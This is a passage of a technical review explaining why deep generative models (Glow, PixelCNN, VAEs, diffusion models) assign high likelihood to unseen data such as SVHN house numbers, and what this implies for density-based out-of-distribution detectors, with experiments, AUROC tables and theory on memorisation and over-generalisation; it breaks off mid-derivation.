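# Why generative models give high likelihood to unseen categories, and what this means for density-based detectors

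## Density models and the detectors built on them

A generative model is a statistical model of a kind of data, such as photographs of everyday objects. Training fits the model to a collection of examples, after which it can produce new ones that resemble them. Many generative models can also compute a likelihood for any input, a number that measures how well the input fits the learned distribution. Since the 1990s engineers have proposed using this number as a safeguard for other systems. For example, a classifier with ten labels assigns one of them to every picture it receives. A generative model trained on the same photographs could screen the classifier's inputs and reject those with a low likelihood, which presumably show something the ten labels do not cover. In practice this often fails. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, call such likelihoods "notoriously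 unreliable indicators" of whether an input belongs to the training distribution.

### Density, likelihood and bits

For a model, an image is a long list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so every image $x$ is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A density $p(x)$ spreads one unit of probability over that space. Its value at a single point is not a probability, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, take care to say. A probability comes only from integrating over a region $\Omega$:

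$$P(\Omega) = \int_\Omega p(x)\,dx$$

A density can be larger than 1. A uniform distribution over an interval of length 0.01 has density 100 throughout the interval, but the probability of landing in it is still 1. Researchers still call an input's density its "likelihood", even when the input looks nothing like the training data.

In thousands of dimensions these values become astronomically large or small, so people work with logarithms, and for images usually with bits per dimension:

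$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

Here $D$ is the number of input values, and fewer bits per dimension mean a higher likelihood. The CIFAR-10 model of Nalisnick and colleagues averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on test photographs, or about 10,600 bits per image, compared with 24,576 bits for the raw pixel values. Even a gap of 0.1 bits per dimension between two images of this size means that one has roughly $2^{307}$ times the likelihood of the other.

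*A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) explains how this unit relates to compressed file size. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a continuous density could reach an unlimited likelihood, even on test data, by putting ever narrower spikes on these values. To prevent this, researchers add random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. The average log-density of the noisy images is then a lower bound on the average log-probability that the model gives the original images. With the sign reversed and base-2 logarithms, that log-probability is the average number of bits per image that a lossless compressor built on the model would need. The 10,600 bits are therefore an upper bound on the average compressed file size.

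Training by maximum likelihood picks the parameters $\theta$ that make the training examples as likely as possible. This is the same as bringing the model $p_\theta$ close to the true data distribution $p^*$, with closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^*}\left[\log \frac{p^*(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^*}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right] - H[p^*]$$

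The last term, the entropy of the data, does not depend on $\theta$. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the average log-likelihood of real data, which is estimated on the training set. As Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) point out in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, the minimum is exactly at $p_\theta = p^*$ if the model can represent any distribution and the average is taken over $p^*$ itself.

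### Four families of model

Autoregressive models take the values of an input in a fixed order and predict each one from those before it. By the chain rule of probability, the predictions multiply to a density for the whole input:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{D} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

PixelCNN (for images) and WaveNet (for sound) predict each value from the ones before it. The log-likelihood is exact, and is the sum of $D$ terms, one for each value. Generating samples is slow because the model must produce the values one at a time, but a detector doesn't need to generate samples.

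A variational autoencoder (VAE) treats each input as the product of a hidden code $z$, usually much shorter than the input. The code follows a simple prior $p(z)$, typically a Gaussian, and a decoder network turns it into a distribution $p(x \mid z)$ over inputs. The likelihood of $x$ is the integral of $p(x \mid z)\,p(z)$ over all possible codes, which is intractable for a neural decoder. The VAE gets around this with a second network, the encoder $q(z \mid x)$, which proposes codes that could plausibly have produced $x$. Training maximises the right-hand side of

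$$\log p(x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the codes near the prior. A VAE yields a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and Duarte and colleagues warn that this bound can be far below the true value.

With normalizing flows there is no gap. A flow is an invertible network $f$ that carries each input to a point $z = f(x)$ in a space of the same dimension, where the density $p_Z$ is a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives

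$$p_X(x) = p_Z(f(x))\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ expands or shrinks volume around $x$. Where $f$ spreads a small patch of data space over a large patch of $z$-space, the small patch holds all the probability of the large one, which raises the density at $x$. The determinant of a 3,072-by-3,072 matrix is slow to compute, so flows such as RealNVP and Glow use layers that copy half of the values unchanged, then scale and shift the other half by amounts computed from the copied half. This makes the matrix triangular, so its log-determinant is the sum of the log scale factors. Nalisnick and colleagues concentrated on flows partly because flows give exact likelihoods.

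Diffusion models generate data by gradually denoising Gaussian noise. Training corrupts an example with noise of random strength and penalises the network for the squared error in its estimate of that noise. This loss contains no likelihood term, but a suitably weighted sum of the denoising errors over all noise levels gives a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, much as in a VAE. The trained network also defines a deterministic flow through an ordinary differential equation, and integrating that equation from the input back to noise gives the log-likelihood itself, up to numerical error. The integration takes a lot of computation, which a detector can avoid by using the denoising loss as its score.

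Nalisnick and colleagues left generative adversarial networks (GANs), the other well-known family of image generators, out of their comparison because GANs provide no tractable likelihood.

### From a density to a detector

To build a density detector, an engineer fits a model to legitimate data, computes the log-likelihoods of held-out legitimate inputs, and sets a threshold below which, say, 5% of them fall. With 10,000 held-out inputs, the threshold is about the 500th lowest score. The detector rejects every input that scores lower, which may mean passing it to a person or declining to classify it. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, a 2023 master's thesis, shows what most people probably picture, a density that is high around photographs of cars and trucks and low around a deer far from them.

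The 5% is the false-alarm rate, the share of legitimate inputs that the detector rejects. Setting it requires no strange examples. Bomatter and colleagues make this point about a score of their own, and it holds for any score, provided that future legitimate inputs resemble those used for calibration. The share of strange inputs that get through is harder to control because it depends on inputs that nobody has collected yet.

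Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, write the rule as a division of the input space in which the detector accepts the set $\{x : p(x) > \lambda\}$, with $\lambda$ chosen so that this set contains 95% of the probability. Infinitely many other regions also contain 95%. The density rule selects the one with the densest points, which is also the smallest by volume.

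Le Lan and Dinh credit the method to Christopher Bishop, as do Nalisnick and colleagues. When Bishop wrote *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), industrial users of neural networks had trouble showing that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. One important potential source of errors was input that differed significantly from the training data. Bishop studied how an input's novelty relates to the reliability of the network's output, described a quantitative way to assess novelty, and demonstrated it on the monitoring of oil flow in multiphase pipelines.

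Other researchers were using similar methods at the time, and parts of the idea were older. *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (Roberts and Tarassenko, 1994) fitted a mixture of Gaussians to "normal" states and used a novelty threshold to detect epileptic seizures in medical recordings. Smyth's *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* dealt with faults in the large ground antennas that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses to track spacecraft. It paired a classifier of known faults with a density model of the sensor data, and cited work from 1977 for the practice of thresholding input densities. Smyth thought that choosing the threshold directly was "itself problematic", so he assumed a flat density for unknown faults and a prior probability that one would occur, then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of an unknown fault given the data.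 When he tested the system on known faults that he had left out of the classifier's training, it flagged all of them as unknown.

Smyth's density model used only two of the twelve available features, because generative models of that era worked poorly with many dimensions. Deep generative models seemed to remove this obstacle by modeling the density of thousands of pixel values, as a Gaussian mixture had done for two sensor features. Bishop's proposal therefore continued to receive support. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a 2017 panel discussion as a recent endorsement, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey, describes density models as well suited to serving as a separate "novelty rejector".

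### Measuring a detector, and what it should catch

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one drawn from a distribution other than the training distribution. To test a detector, researchers score a set of legitimate test inputs and a set of OOD inputs and measure how well the scores separate the two sets. They usually summarize the separation with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of legitimate inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the score threshold moves through all its possible values.

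The AUROC can be read more simply as the chance that a random legitimate input scores as more normal than a random OOD input. Suppose three legitimate images get 3.1, 3.4 and 3.9 bits per dimension and three OOD images get 3.3, 4.2 and 4.5. The legitimate image has the lower figure in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A perfect detector reaches 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0.5 indicates overlap, where both sets get about the same likelihoods. A value below 0.5 indicates inversion, where the OOD data tend to get the higher likelihoods.

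AUROC is a poor guide to a detector's performance at any particular threshold. If in-distribution and OOD scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 catches only about 57% of OOD inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Papers also define "false positive" differently. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) counts normal inputs as positives, so a false positive is a missed anomaly, whereas Bomatter and colleagues use the term for a false alarm.

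Yang and colleagues also distinguish two ways in which data can depart from the training distribution. Under covariate shift, the appearance of the inputs changes but the set of labels stays the same, so a sketch of a car still has the label "car". Under semantic shift, the objects themselves are new. For example, trucks are an unseen category for a model trained on the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. A density detector uses only the input $x$, not its label. It may still detect trucks because, as Yang and colleagues note in their survey, a change in the distribution of labels also changes the distribution of inputs. Because the detector relies on changes in the inputs, it may also reject the sketch of a car, which the user might want to keep.

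OOD data also differ in how far they lie from the training data. Near OOD data look much like the training data, as the trucks do, or the digits 6 to 9 for a model trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 5. Far OOD data come from a different source. For a CIFAR-10 model, a common choice is SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from Google Street View. The difference between near and far is one of degree. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021), work on novelty detection and open-set recognition usually holds out classes from one dataset, while work labelled OOD detection usually brings in another dataset. Using another dataset mixes the two shifts, since house numbers differ from photographs of animals and vehicles in framing, texture and colour as well as in what they depict. Held-out classes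 come closer to isolating the semantic shift.

### The density argument

The reasoning behind density detectors usually stays implicit. Spelled out, the density argument has three premises:

1. The model's density is close to the true density of the training distribution, also away from the training data.
2. Unseen categories have low true density.
3. Legitimate inputs rarely have density that low.

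So a threshold on the model's density separates unseen categories from legitimate inputs.

Nobody knows the true density, so practitioners rely on the first premise and, as Le Lan and Dinh describe it, plug the model's estimate into a rule meant for the true density. The estimate only has to be accurate enough that its errors do not move inputs across the threshold. However, it needs that accuracy where unseen categories lie, and by definition the training set has no examples there.

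The second premise is appealing largely because people ordinarily call strange things unlikely, and statisticians call $p(x)$ the "likelihood". It also looks almost trivially true in the nine-class example. If the training distribution contains no trucks, the true density at a photograph of a truck should be about zero.

The third premise is that legitimate inputs rarely score as low as unseen categories do, so that some threshold lies above nearly all of the unseen inputs and below nearly all of the legitimate ones. Calibration doesn't establish this, because an engineer can pick a threshold that only 5% of legitimate inputs fall below for any model, even a useless one. Without a gap between the two groups' scores, a detector can meet its 5% target exactly and still accept every truck.

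## Experiments in which unseen kinds of data score high

The density argument predicts that a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles will give house numbers a low likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues checked this with Glow, in a version small enough to fit on one graphics processor. They trained one model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Then they computed likelihoods for test images from the same collection and for images of the same size from a collection absent from training. These were SVHN house numbers for the CIFAR-10 model and MNIST handwritten digits for the FashionMNIST model. The averages, in bits per dimension, were:

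| Glow trained on | Its training images | Its test images | Unseen collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

Lower figures mean higher likelihoods, so in both cases the unseen images had higher likelihoods than the test images and even the training images. The gap between SVHN and the CIFAR-10 test set is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image, nearly a third of the bits needed to encode a CIFAR-10 image. The histograms show the whole set of house numbers shifted towards higher likelihoods, so a few outliers do not explain the averages.

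Nalisnick and colleagues also trained a Glow model on SVHN itself, and it needed 2.057 bits per dimension for SVHN test images. The CIFAR-10 model came within a third of a bit of that, although it was not trained on images of house numbers.

The effect also appears with other datasets and other models. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, gave higher likelihood to SVHN than to CelebA. One trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, gave much higher likelihood to SVHN than to ImageNet, and modestly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. RealNVP, another well-known flow, behaved like Glow. So did a PixelCNN and a VAE on both original pairs, although these models compute or bound the likelihood in quite different ways. Nalisnick and colleagues note that Choi and Jang had independently found the same result for Glow on CIFAR-10 and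 SVHN.

The paper also tested several possible ways to remove the effect. Stopping training early would not have helped, since SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models, each trained from a different starting point, left the histograms almost unchanged. An average of five likelihoods is at least a fifth of the largest one, so it can be at most 2.3 bits below the highest of the five, while the gap was about 3,300 bits. The ensemble could have helped only if all five models had given SVHN a low likelihood.

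In a third attempt, Nalisnick and colleagues compared the two terms in a flow's log-likelihood. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers (SVHN), but the volume term was higher by a larger amount. They therefore trained a version of Glow in which the volume term is the same for every input, and SVHN still got the higher likelihood. They attribute this to the smaller variance of SVHN's pixel values, an explanation examined in a later section.

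The effect disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. A Glow model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST a lower likelihood than MNIST. A density-based detector trained on house numbers would therefore reject photographs of dogs, while one trained on photographs of dogs and other objects would accept house numbers. The CIFAR-10 model also gives random noise a very low likelihood. The noise scored 15.773 bits per dimension, about twice the 8 bits of the raw pixel values. A uniformly grey image scored only 0.589, a far higher likelihood than the average for any of the sets of photographs.

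These results contradict the conclusion of the density argument without showing which premise is wrong. The model may put far too much density on house numbers, which would make the first premise false. But nobody knows the true density of CIFAR-10 at a picture of a house number, so it could also be higher than people suppose, which would make the second premise false.

### Inversion and overlap

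Later papers report the same failure as an AUROC. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained PixelCNN++, a refinement of PixelCNN, and got 0.095 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.089 for FashionMNIST against MNIST. A random CIFAR-10 image thus had a higher likelihood than a random SVHN image in fewer than one pair out of ten. The FashionMNIST figure varied little between training runs, with a standard error of 0.002 over ten runs. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, still start from an AUROC below 0.1 for flows on the CIFAR-10 and SVHN pair.

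The most useful figures come from *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026). Kim, Phee and Yoon trained Glow on four image collections and tested most of the possible pairs. In the table, rows are training collections, columns are OOD collections, and a dash means there is no result.

| Trained on | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
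|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.072 | – | 0.526 | 0.509 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.085 | 0.486 | – | – |
| CelebA | 0.154 | 0.748 | – | – |
| SVHN | – | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.985 |

The first column shows inversion. The last row has the same SVHN pairs the other way round, and there the detector is nearly perfect.

With the two CIFAR collections, the likelihoods overlap instead, and the AUROC is close to 0.5 whichever one the model trains on. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, such as mushrooms and keyboards, and its images come from the same large pool of web pictures as those of CIFAR-10. Likelihoods usually overlap when new categories come from the same source as the training data. A deployed system would often face this situation, with the same camera and a new kind of object. Overlap can also occur without a shared source, as when the CIFAR-10 model had an AUROC of 0.509 on celebrity faces.

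With a threshold set at a 5% false-alarm rate, overlap and inversion have similar effects. If unseen images have exactly the same distribution of likelihoods as legitimate ones, 95% of them pass, and under a strong inversion nearly all of them do. But inverted scores are still informative. An AUROC of 0.072 means that likelihood separates photographs from house numbers quite well, only in the wrong order, so a rule that rejected unusually *high* likelihoods would reach 0.928 on this pair. That rule would do badly on the reverse pair, and an engineer who has no OOD examples can't know which rule to use. Under complete overlap, no rule based on the likelihood alone can separate the two sets. Overlap therefore seems to be the harder problem, although inversion gets most of the attention, probably because it is so odd.

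### Leaving out one class

Most of the experiments so far compare whole datasets, and Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that such comparisons measure the wrong thing. A user who wants to catch unfamiliar objects usually wants the system to cope with a new camera or image format. But datasets differ in these respects because different people collected, cropped and compressed the images. A detector can score well by picking up these differences and still fail completely on a new object photographed in the usual way. The objects in the second dataset may not even be new. Tiny ImageNet, a popular OOD set for CIFAR-10 models, contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are also in CIFAR-10, so the benchmark rewards a detector for rejecting familiar objects.

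An experiment by Kim and Yoon supports this objection. They added Gaussian noise to the SVHN images before scoring them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. Once the standard deviation of the noise passed about 0.01, the AUROC rose to nearly 1. The images still showed the same house numbers, so a measure of how unfamiliar their content is should hardly have changed.

Ahmed and Courville recommend a hold-out-class test. For a dataset with ten classes, the researcher trains ten models, each with a different class missing, and measures how well each model flags the class it lacks. One CIFAR-10 model, for example, trains without trucks and then has to pick them out of test images of all ten classes. The trucks were collected in the same way as the other images, so the main difference is the object itself. Testing every class in turn also keeps the result from depending on one easy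 held-out class. For a harder version, Ahmed and Courville assembled groups of similar ImageNet classes, including twelve kinds of hound and six kinds of spider, so that a model might have to detect a black widow after training on the other five spiders. They prefer average precision to AUROC because strange inputs are rare in practice and AUROC doesn't depend on how rare they are.

Ahmed and Courville tested classifiers. For density models of images, a similar test is to distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, which have different objects but come from the same source. Glow performed at chance on this test. But Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, computed likelihoods with a diffusion model trained on the internal features of an image classifier instead of on pixels, and got an AUROC of 0.869 with CIFAR-10 as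 the training data and 0.731 with CIFAR-100. So the images contain information that distinguishes the new categories, but Glow's likelihood for the raw pixels barely reflects it.

### Bacteria discovered later

Ren and colleagues built a benchmark in which the unseen categories are newly discovered bacteria. Laboratories identify bacteria from fragments of DNA, for instance in the blood of a patient with sepsis, but a classifier can only identify bacteria that are in its training data. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that nobody has yet described, so a classifier in real use would often encounter unseen classes.

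The benchmark divides bacterial classes by date of discovery. It uses ten classes known before 2011 as the training distribution, sixty discovered between 2011 and 2016 for tuning, and sixty discovered after 2016 for the final test. Ren and colleagues cut the genomes into fragments of 250 letters, a common length for sequencing machines, and trained a recurrent network to predict each letter (A, C, G or T) from those before it. These predictions give the fragment's exact likelihood by the chain rule, as in PixelCNN.

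The AUROC of this likelihood was 0.626, so the scores of known and new bacteria mostly overlapped. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal variance, a detector with this AUROC would catch about 12% of the new bacteria at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Ren and colleagues found that the likelihood depended heavily on a fragment's GC-content, the share of its letters that are G or C. GC-content ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria, but related groups tend to have similar values. A fragment from an unknown class can get a high likelihood just because of its GC-content.

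The task is hard for other methods too. A classifier's confidence in its top answer, a common alternative score, reached 0.634, hardly better than the likelihood. A poor result on this benchmark therefore does not show a defect specific to density models. However, Ren and colleagues did clearly better with a likelihood ratio, which a later section covers, so the fragments do contain usable information that the plain likelihood does not capture.

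This result also matters because the data are so unlike images. They have no smooth backgrounds, and the model uses no convolutions. Each position takes one of only four values, so the likelihood of a fragment is an actual probability and the puzzles about continuous densities don't arise. Even so, this probability separates new classes from old ones only slightly better than chance.

### A newer and larger model

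Glow and PixelCNN++ are old models, and better generators might give more sensible likelihoods. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested the Diffusion Transformer, which was trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet and generates 256-by-256 images. The score was the model's denoising loss. The OOD data came from Describable Textures, which contains close-ups of surfaces such as striped ones, and iNaturalist, which contains wildlife photographs.

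The detector did reasonably well on iNaturalist, but Li and colleagues write that it "fails catastrophically" on the textures. When they added noise to texture images and had the model remove it, the model often restored the images accurately, although it had never trained on that collection. The detector uses low denoising error as a sign of familiar data.

The Diffusion Transformer works on compressed codes that a separate network computes from the image, so the score does not directly measure the density of pixels. The score also only approximates a bound on the log-likelihood, and the exact value could in principle rank the images differently. A practitioner would probably still use the loss, because it takes much less compute than the exact value.

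Li and colleagues also tested whether a better fit to the training data improves detection. They trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on CelebA and used CIFAR-10 as the unseen data. The flows with the lowest test likelihoods were poor detectors, but as test likelihood improved, the AUROC did not keep rising and eventually fell. If inaccurate densities were the whole problem, the AUROC would probably have improved more steadily. However, test likelihood measures accuracy only where CelebA images lie, and a flow can improve there without improving elsewhere.

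### Density models that pass the test

Some density models do not show the inversion. In *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, Just and Ghosal (2019) repeated the two original comparisons with masked autoregressive flows (MAFs). A MAF shifts and scales each value by amounts that a fully connected network computes from earlier values, with no convolutions. Two MAFs of different sizes reached an AUROC of 1.0 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. So did a much simpler model, a single multivariate Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. Its average log-likelihood was about 5,000 for CIFAR-10 test images and about −199,000 for SVHN house numbers.

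The clothing and digits were harder:

| Trained on FashionMNIST | Log-likelihood of its test images | AUROC against MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 294 | 0.865 |
| Smaller MAF | 613 | 0.918 |
| Larger MAF | 1,749 | 0.735 |
| Block neural autoregressive flow | 1,906 | 0.5 |

A more flexible kind of flow fitted the clothing images best but detected digits no better than chance. Detection improved when Just and Ghosal kept only the 100 principal components, out of 784, along which the images vary most. The same kind of flow then scored 0.991.

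Just and Ghosal conclude that the inversion is specific to models that use convolutions and coupling layers (the layers of RealNVP and Glow that copy half of the values), and that it is mainly an optimisation problem. They also show that the datasets are easy to tell apart. A plane separates FashionMNIST from MNIST, and a classifier with three hidden units correctly labels over 95% of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images from 30 principal components. They take this as evidence that a good density model should have no trouble separating the datasets. But it also supports Ahmed and Courville, because a detector can pass such an easy test without being sensitive to what the images show. Just and Ghosal tested only these two pairs of whole datasets, so their results don't show whether a MAF trained on the other nine CIFAR-10 classes would detect a truck.

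Later results conflict with part of Just and Ghosal's diagnosis, which blames both convolutions and coupling layers. Kim and colleagues trained a RealNVP with fully connected networks on the 1,024 strongest principal components of CIFAR-10, and its AUROC against SVHN was 0.126. Removing the convolutions was therefore not enough to stop the model from usually giving SVHN images the higher likelihood, although it still had coupling layers.

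The two papers may be simple to reconcile. A Gaussian penalises deviations most in directions where the training data hardly vary. If house numbers vary even slightly more than photographs in some of these directions, the penalty could be enormous, which would account for the −199,000. Kim and colleagues may have got a different result because they discarded the two-thirds of directions with the least variation before training their model. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the Gaussian detects a slight difference in pixel statistics between two collections, which would be of little use for detecting new objects from the same source.

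The other large exception is tabular data, where each input is a row of measurements, such as a patient's blood test results. Kim and colleagues ran a simple flow on all 47 tabular datasets of a standard anomaly-detection benchmark, training it on half of the normal rows and testing it on the other half plus the anomalies. Its average AUROC was 0.858, the best of the 14 methods they compared. Its AUROC was below 0.6 on only five datasets and below 0.5 on only one of those (yeast, at 0.465).

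Kim and colleagues count no failures because they use a relative definition. They call the likelihood's behavior counterintuitive only if most rival detectors beat it and all of those that do so beat it by a clear margin. Yeast doesn't qualify, because the closest of the seven rivals that beat the flow there did so by only 0.0002. Of the 13 rivals, 8 also scored below 0.5 on yeast. The definition is reasonable for deciding whether to use a flow or something else. It is less helpful for deciding whether to trust a likelihood threshold, because a detector that does worse than chance lets anomalies through however badly its rivals do. The main finding doesn't depend on the definition, because one literal inversion in 47 datasets is still rare.

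Kim and colleagues point to two differences between tables and images as the reason. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the columns are less strongly correlated than neighbouring pixels. To measure the correlation, they estimated the number of independent directions in which each dataset varies. The estimate for CIFAR-10 was 11, or 0.4% of the number of values, while the estimates for four of the tables were between 39% and 81% of the number of columns.

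Kim and colleagues tested the role of dimension by reducing images to fewer components before training a flow. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and SVHN as the unseen data, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. The inversion was milder, but SVHN images still tended to get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-100 images, even with as few numbers per image as many of the tables have columns. Dimension alone therefore can't explain why tables are different. The benchmark of 47 tables also left out raw genomic tables, which can have tens of thousands of strongly correlated columns and in that respect are more like images than like the tables it included.

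## What over-generalisation means and why maximum likelihood permits it

The models that gave house numbers a high likelihood were trained to maximise the likelihood of photographs, or an approximation to it. A density must integrate to 1, so raising it for photographs must lower it elsewhere. This constraint doesn't determine where the density decreases, although *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) explains that it is the natural reason to expect a flow to detect unfamiliar images. The density could decrease for random noise, which accounts for nearly all possible images, and stay high for house numbers.

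### Memorising, generalising and over-generalising

A density model memorises when it concentrates its probability on the training examples. The extreme case is a lookup table. For CIFAR-10, the table would give each of the 50,000 training images a probability of 1/50,000, so encoding one would take only 15.6 bits, or 0.005 bits per dimension. Glow needs 3.386 bits per dimension for the same images. However, the table would give every other image, including test photographs, a probability of zero. Theis and colleagues point out that a large enough table would still generate convincing pictures.

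Memorising is a matter of degree. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) measures it for a single example $x_i$ by comparing models that trained on the full dataset $\mathcal{D}$ with models that trained on everything except $x_i$:

$$M_i = \log p(x_i \mid \mathcal{D}) - \log p(x_i \mid \mathcal{D}\setminus\{x_i\})$$

A score of zero means that including the example made no difference to its likelihood. Other definitions need only samples. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) counts a generated sample as memorised if its squared distance to the nearest training example is at most a small fixed fraction of its squared distance to the second nearest.

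A model generalises when it gives substantial probability to data that are missing from the training set but come from the same distribution. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) splits this into novelty, which means the samples are not copies, and fidelity, which means they match the true distribution. A model needs both, since copying the training images achieves only fidelity and producing pure noise achieves only novelty. Glow seems to generalise well by the usual test, since it uses only 0.078 more bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images than on training images.

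Over-generalising means placing probability where the data distribution has none or almost none. In Marion and Wu's terms, the model goes too far towards novelty at the expense of fidelity. Some researchers use the word for a fault of classifiers. Spigler (2017), in *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks*, applies it to a network that assigns every input to one of its known classes, so that a classifier of the digits 0 and 6 labels a 9 as a 6. One possible remedy Spigler mentions is to model the distribution of the inputs, as Bishop proposed. This fails if the density model over-generalises too.

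### A useful model stops short of the optimum

The lookup table is the best possible solution to the training problem. Kirichenko and colleagues make the same point about flows: the density that maximises likelihood would be positive only at the training points, and would not extend even to test images from the same collection. Diffusion models have a similar optimum. Marion and Wu explain that the minimum of the denoising loss corresponds to a mixture of Gaussians centred on the training images, and that sampling from it yields near-exact copies. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) reports a 2025 result by Bertrand and colleagues that the exact solution for flow matching, a closely related training method, also reproduces only training samples. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that a network generalises precisely when it fails to fit that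 solution.

Any useful model therefore puts some of its probability away from the training points. Marion and Wu think researchers largely understand why diffusion models do this. The number of training steps before memorisation begins grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so training on a large dataset ends long before that point. In their own experiments, on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, larger datasets delayed memorisation and larger networks brought it forward. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, however, describes whether diffusion models truly generalise as unresolved. Marion and Wu do agree that what a model learns before it starts to memorise is still a large open question. The answer matters for density-based detectors because what the model learns in place of the training set determines where it puts the rest of its probability.

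The training objective leaves this almost entirely open. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density $p$, any finite training set and any finite set of outside points, there is another density that agrees with $p$ at every training point and is at least $c$ at every outside point, for any $c$ one likes. The proof is short:

1. Draw a small ball around each training point. Because $p$ is bounded, the balls together hold at most half of the probability once they are small enough. Leave the density inside them alone.
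2. Draw balls around the outside points, with a total volume of $1/(2c)$.
3. Move all the probability from outside the first set of balls, which is at least half, into the second set and spread it evenly. The density there is now at least $\tfrac{1}{2} \div \tfrac{1}{2c} = c$.

The training likelihood is unchanged, even though the outside points could be images of house numbers and $c$ could be far higher than the density of any photograph.

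The new density is zero everywhere else, including at test photographs, so computing a test likelihood would immediately reveal the problem. The proposition therefore shows only what the training likelihood does not constrain. A good *test* likelihood rules out this particular construction, but it hardly limits how much density house numbers can get, as the next two subsections show.

Kirichenko and colleagues also imagine a less contrived case, in which two distributions are fitted to celebrity faces. One spreads its probability over all pictures of faces, including slightly noisy or brightened ones, roughly as a person might describe the collection. The other covers all smooth, structured images, including house numbers, but no noisy faces. If both are uniform over regions of equal volume, they give the training images the same likelihood, so maximum likelihood does not favour either. Kirichenko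 and colleagues argue that the architecture's inductive bias then determines which one the model learns, as the next section describes.

Flows have the capacity to represent a density that is high on photographs and low on house numbers, but ordinary training doesn't require them to learn one. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, and this worked in both directions for CIFAR-10 with SVHN, CIFAR-10 with CelebA, and FashionMNIST with MNIST.

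### Missing data costs far more than spilled probability

Maximum likelihood minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)$, which is an average over the true distribution $p^*$. A region where $p^*$ is zero contributes nothing to this average, however much probability the model puts there. Probability placed there worsens the fit only indirectly, by leaving less for real data.

This indirect cost is easy to calculate. Suppose a model is perfect except that it spills a share $s$ of its probability into regions where data never occur. On real data its density is then $(1-s)\,p^*(x)$, and the divergence is

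$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta) = \log_2 \frac{1}{1-s} \ \text{bits}$$

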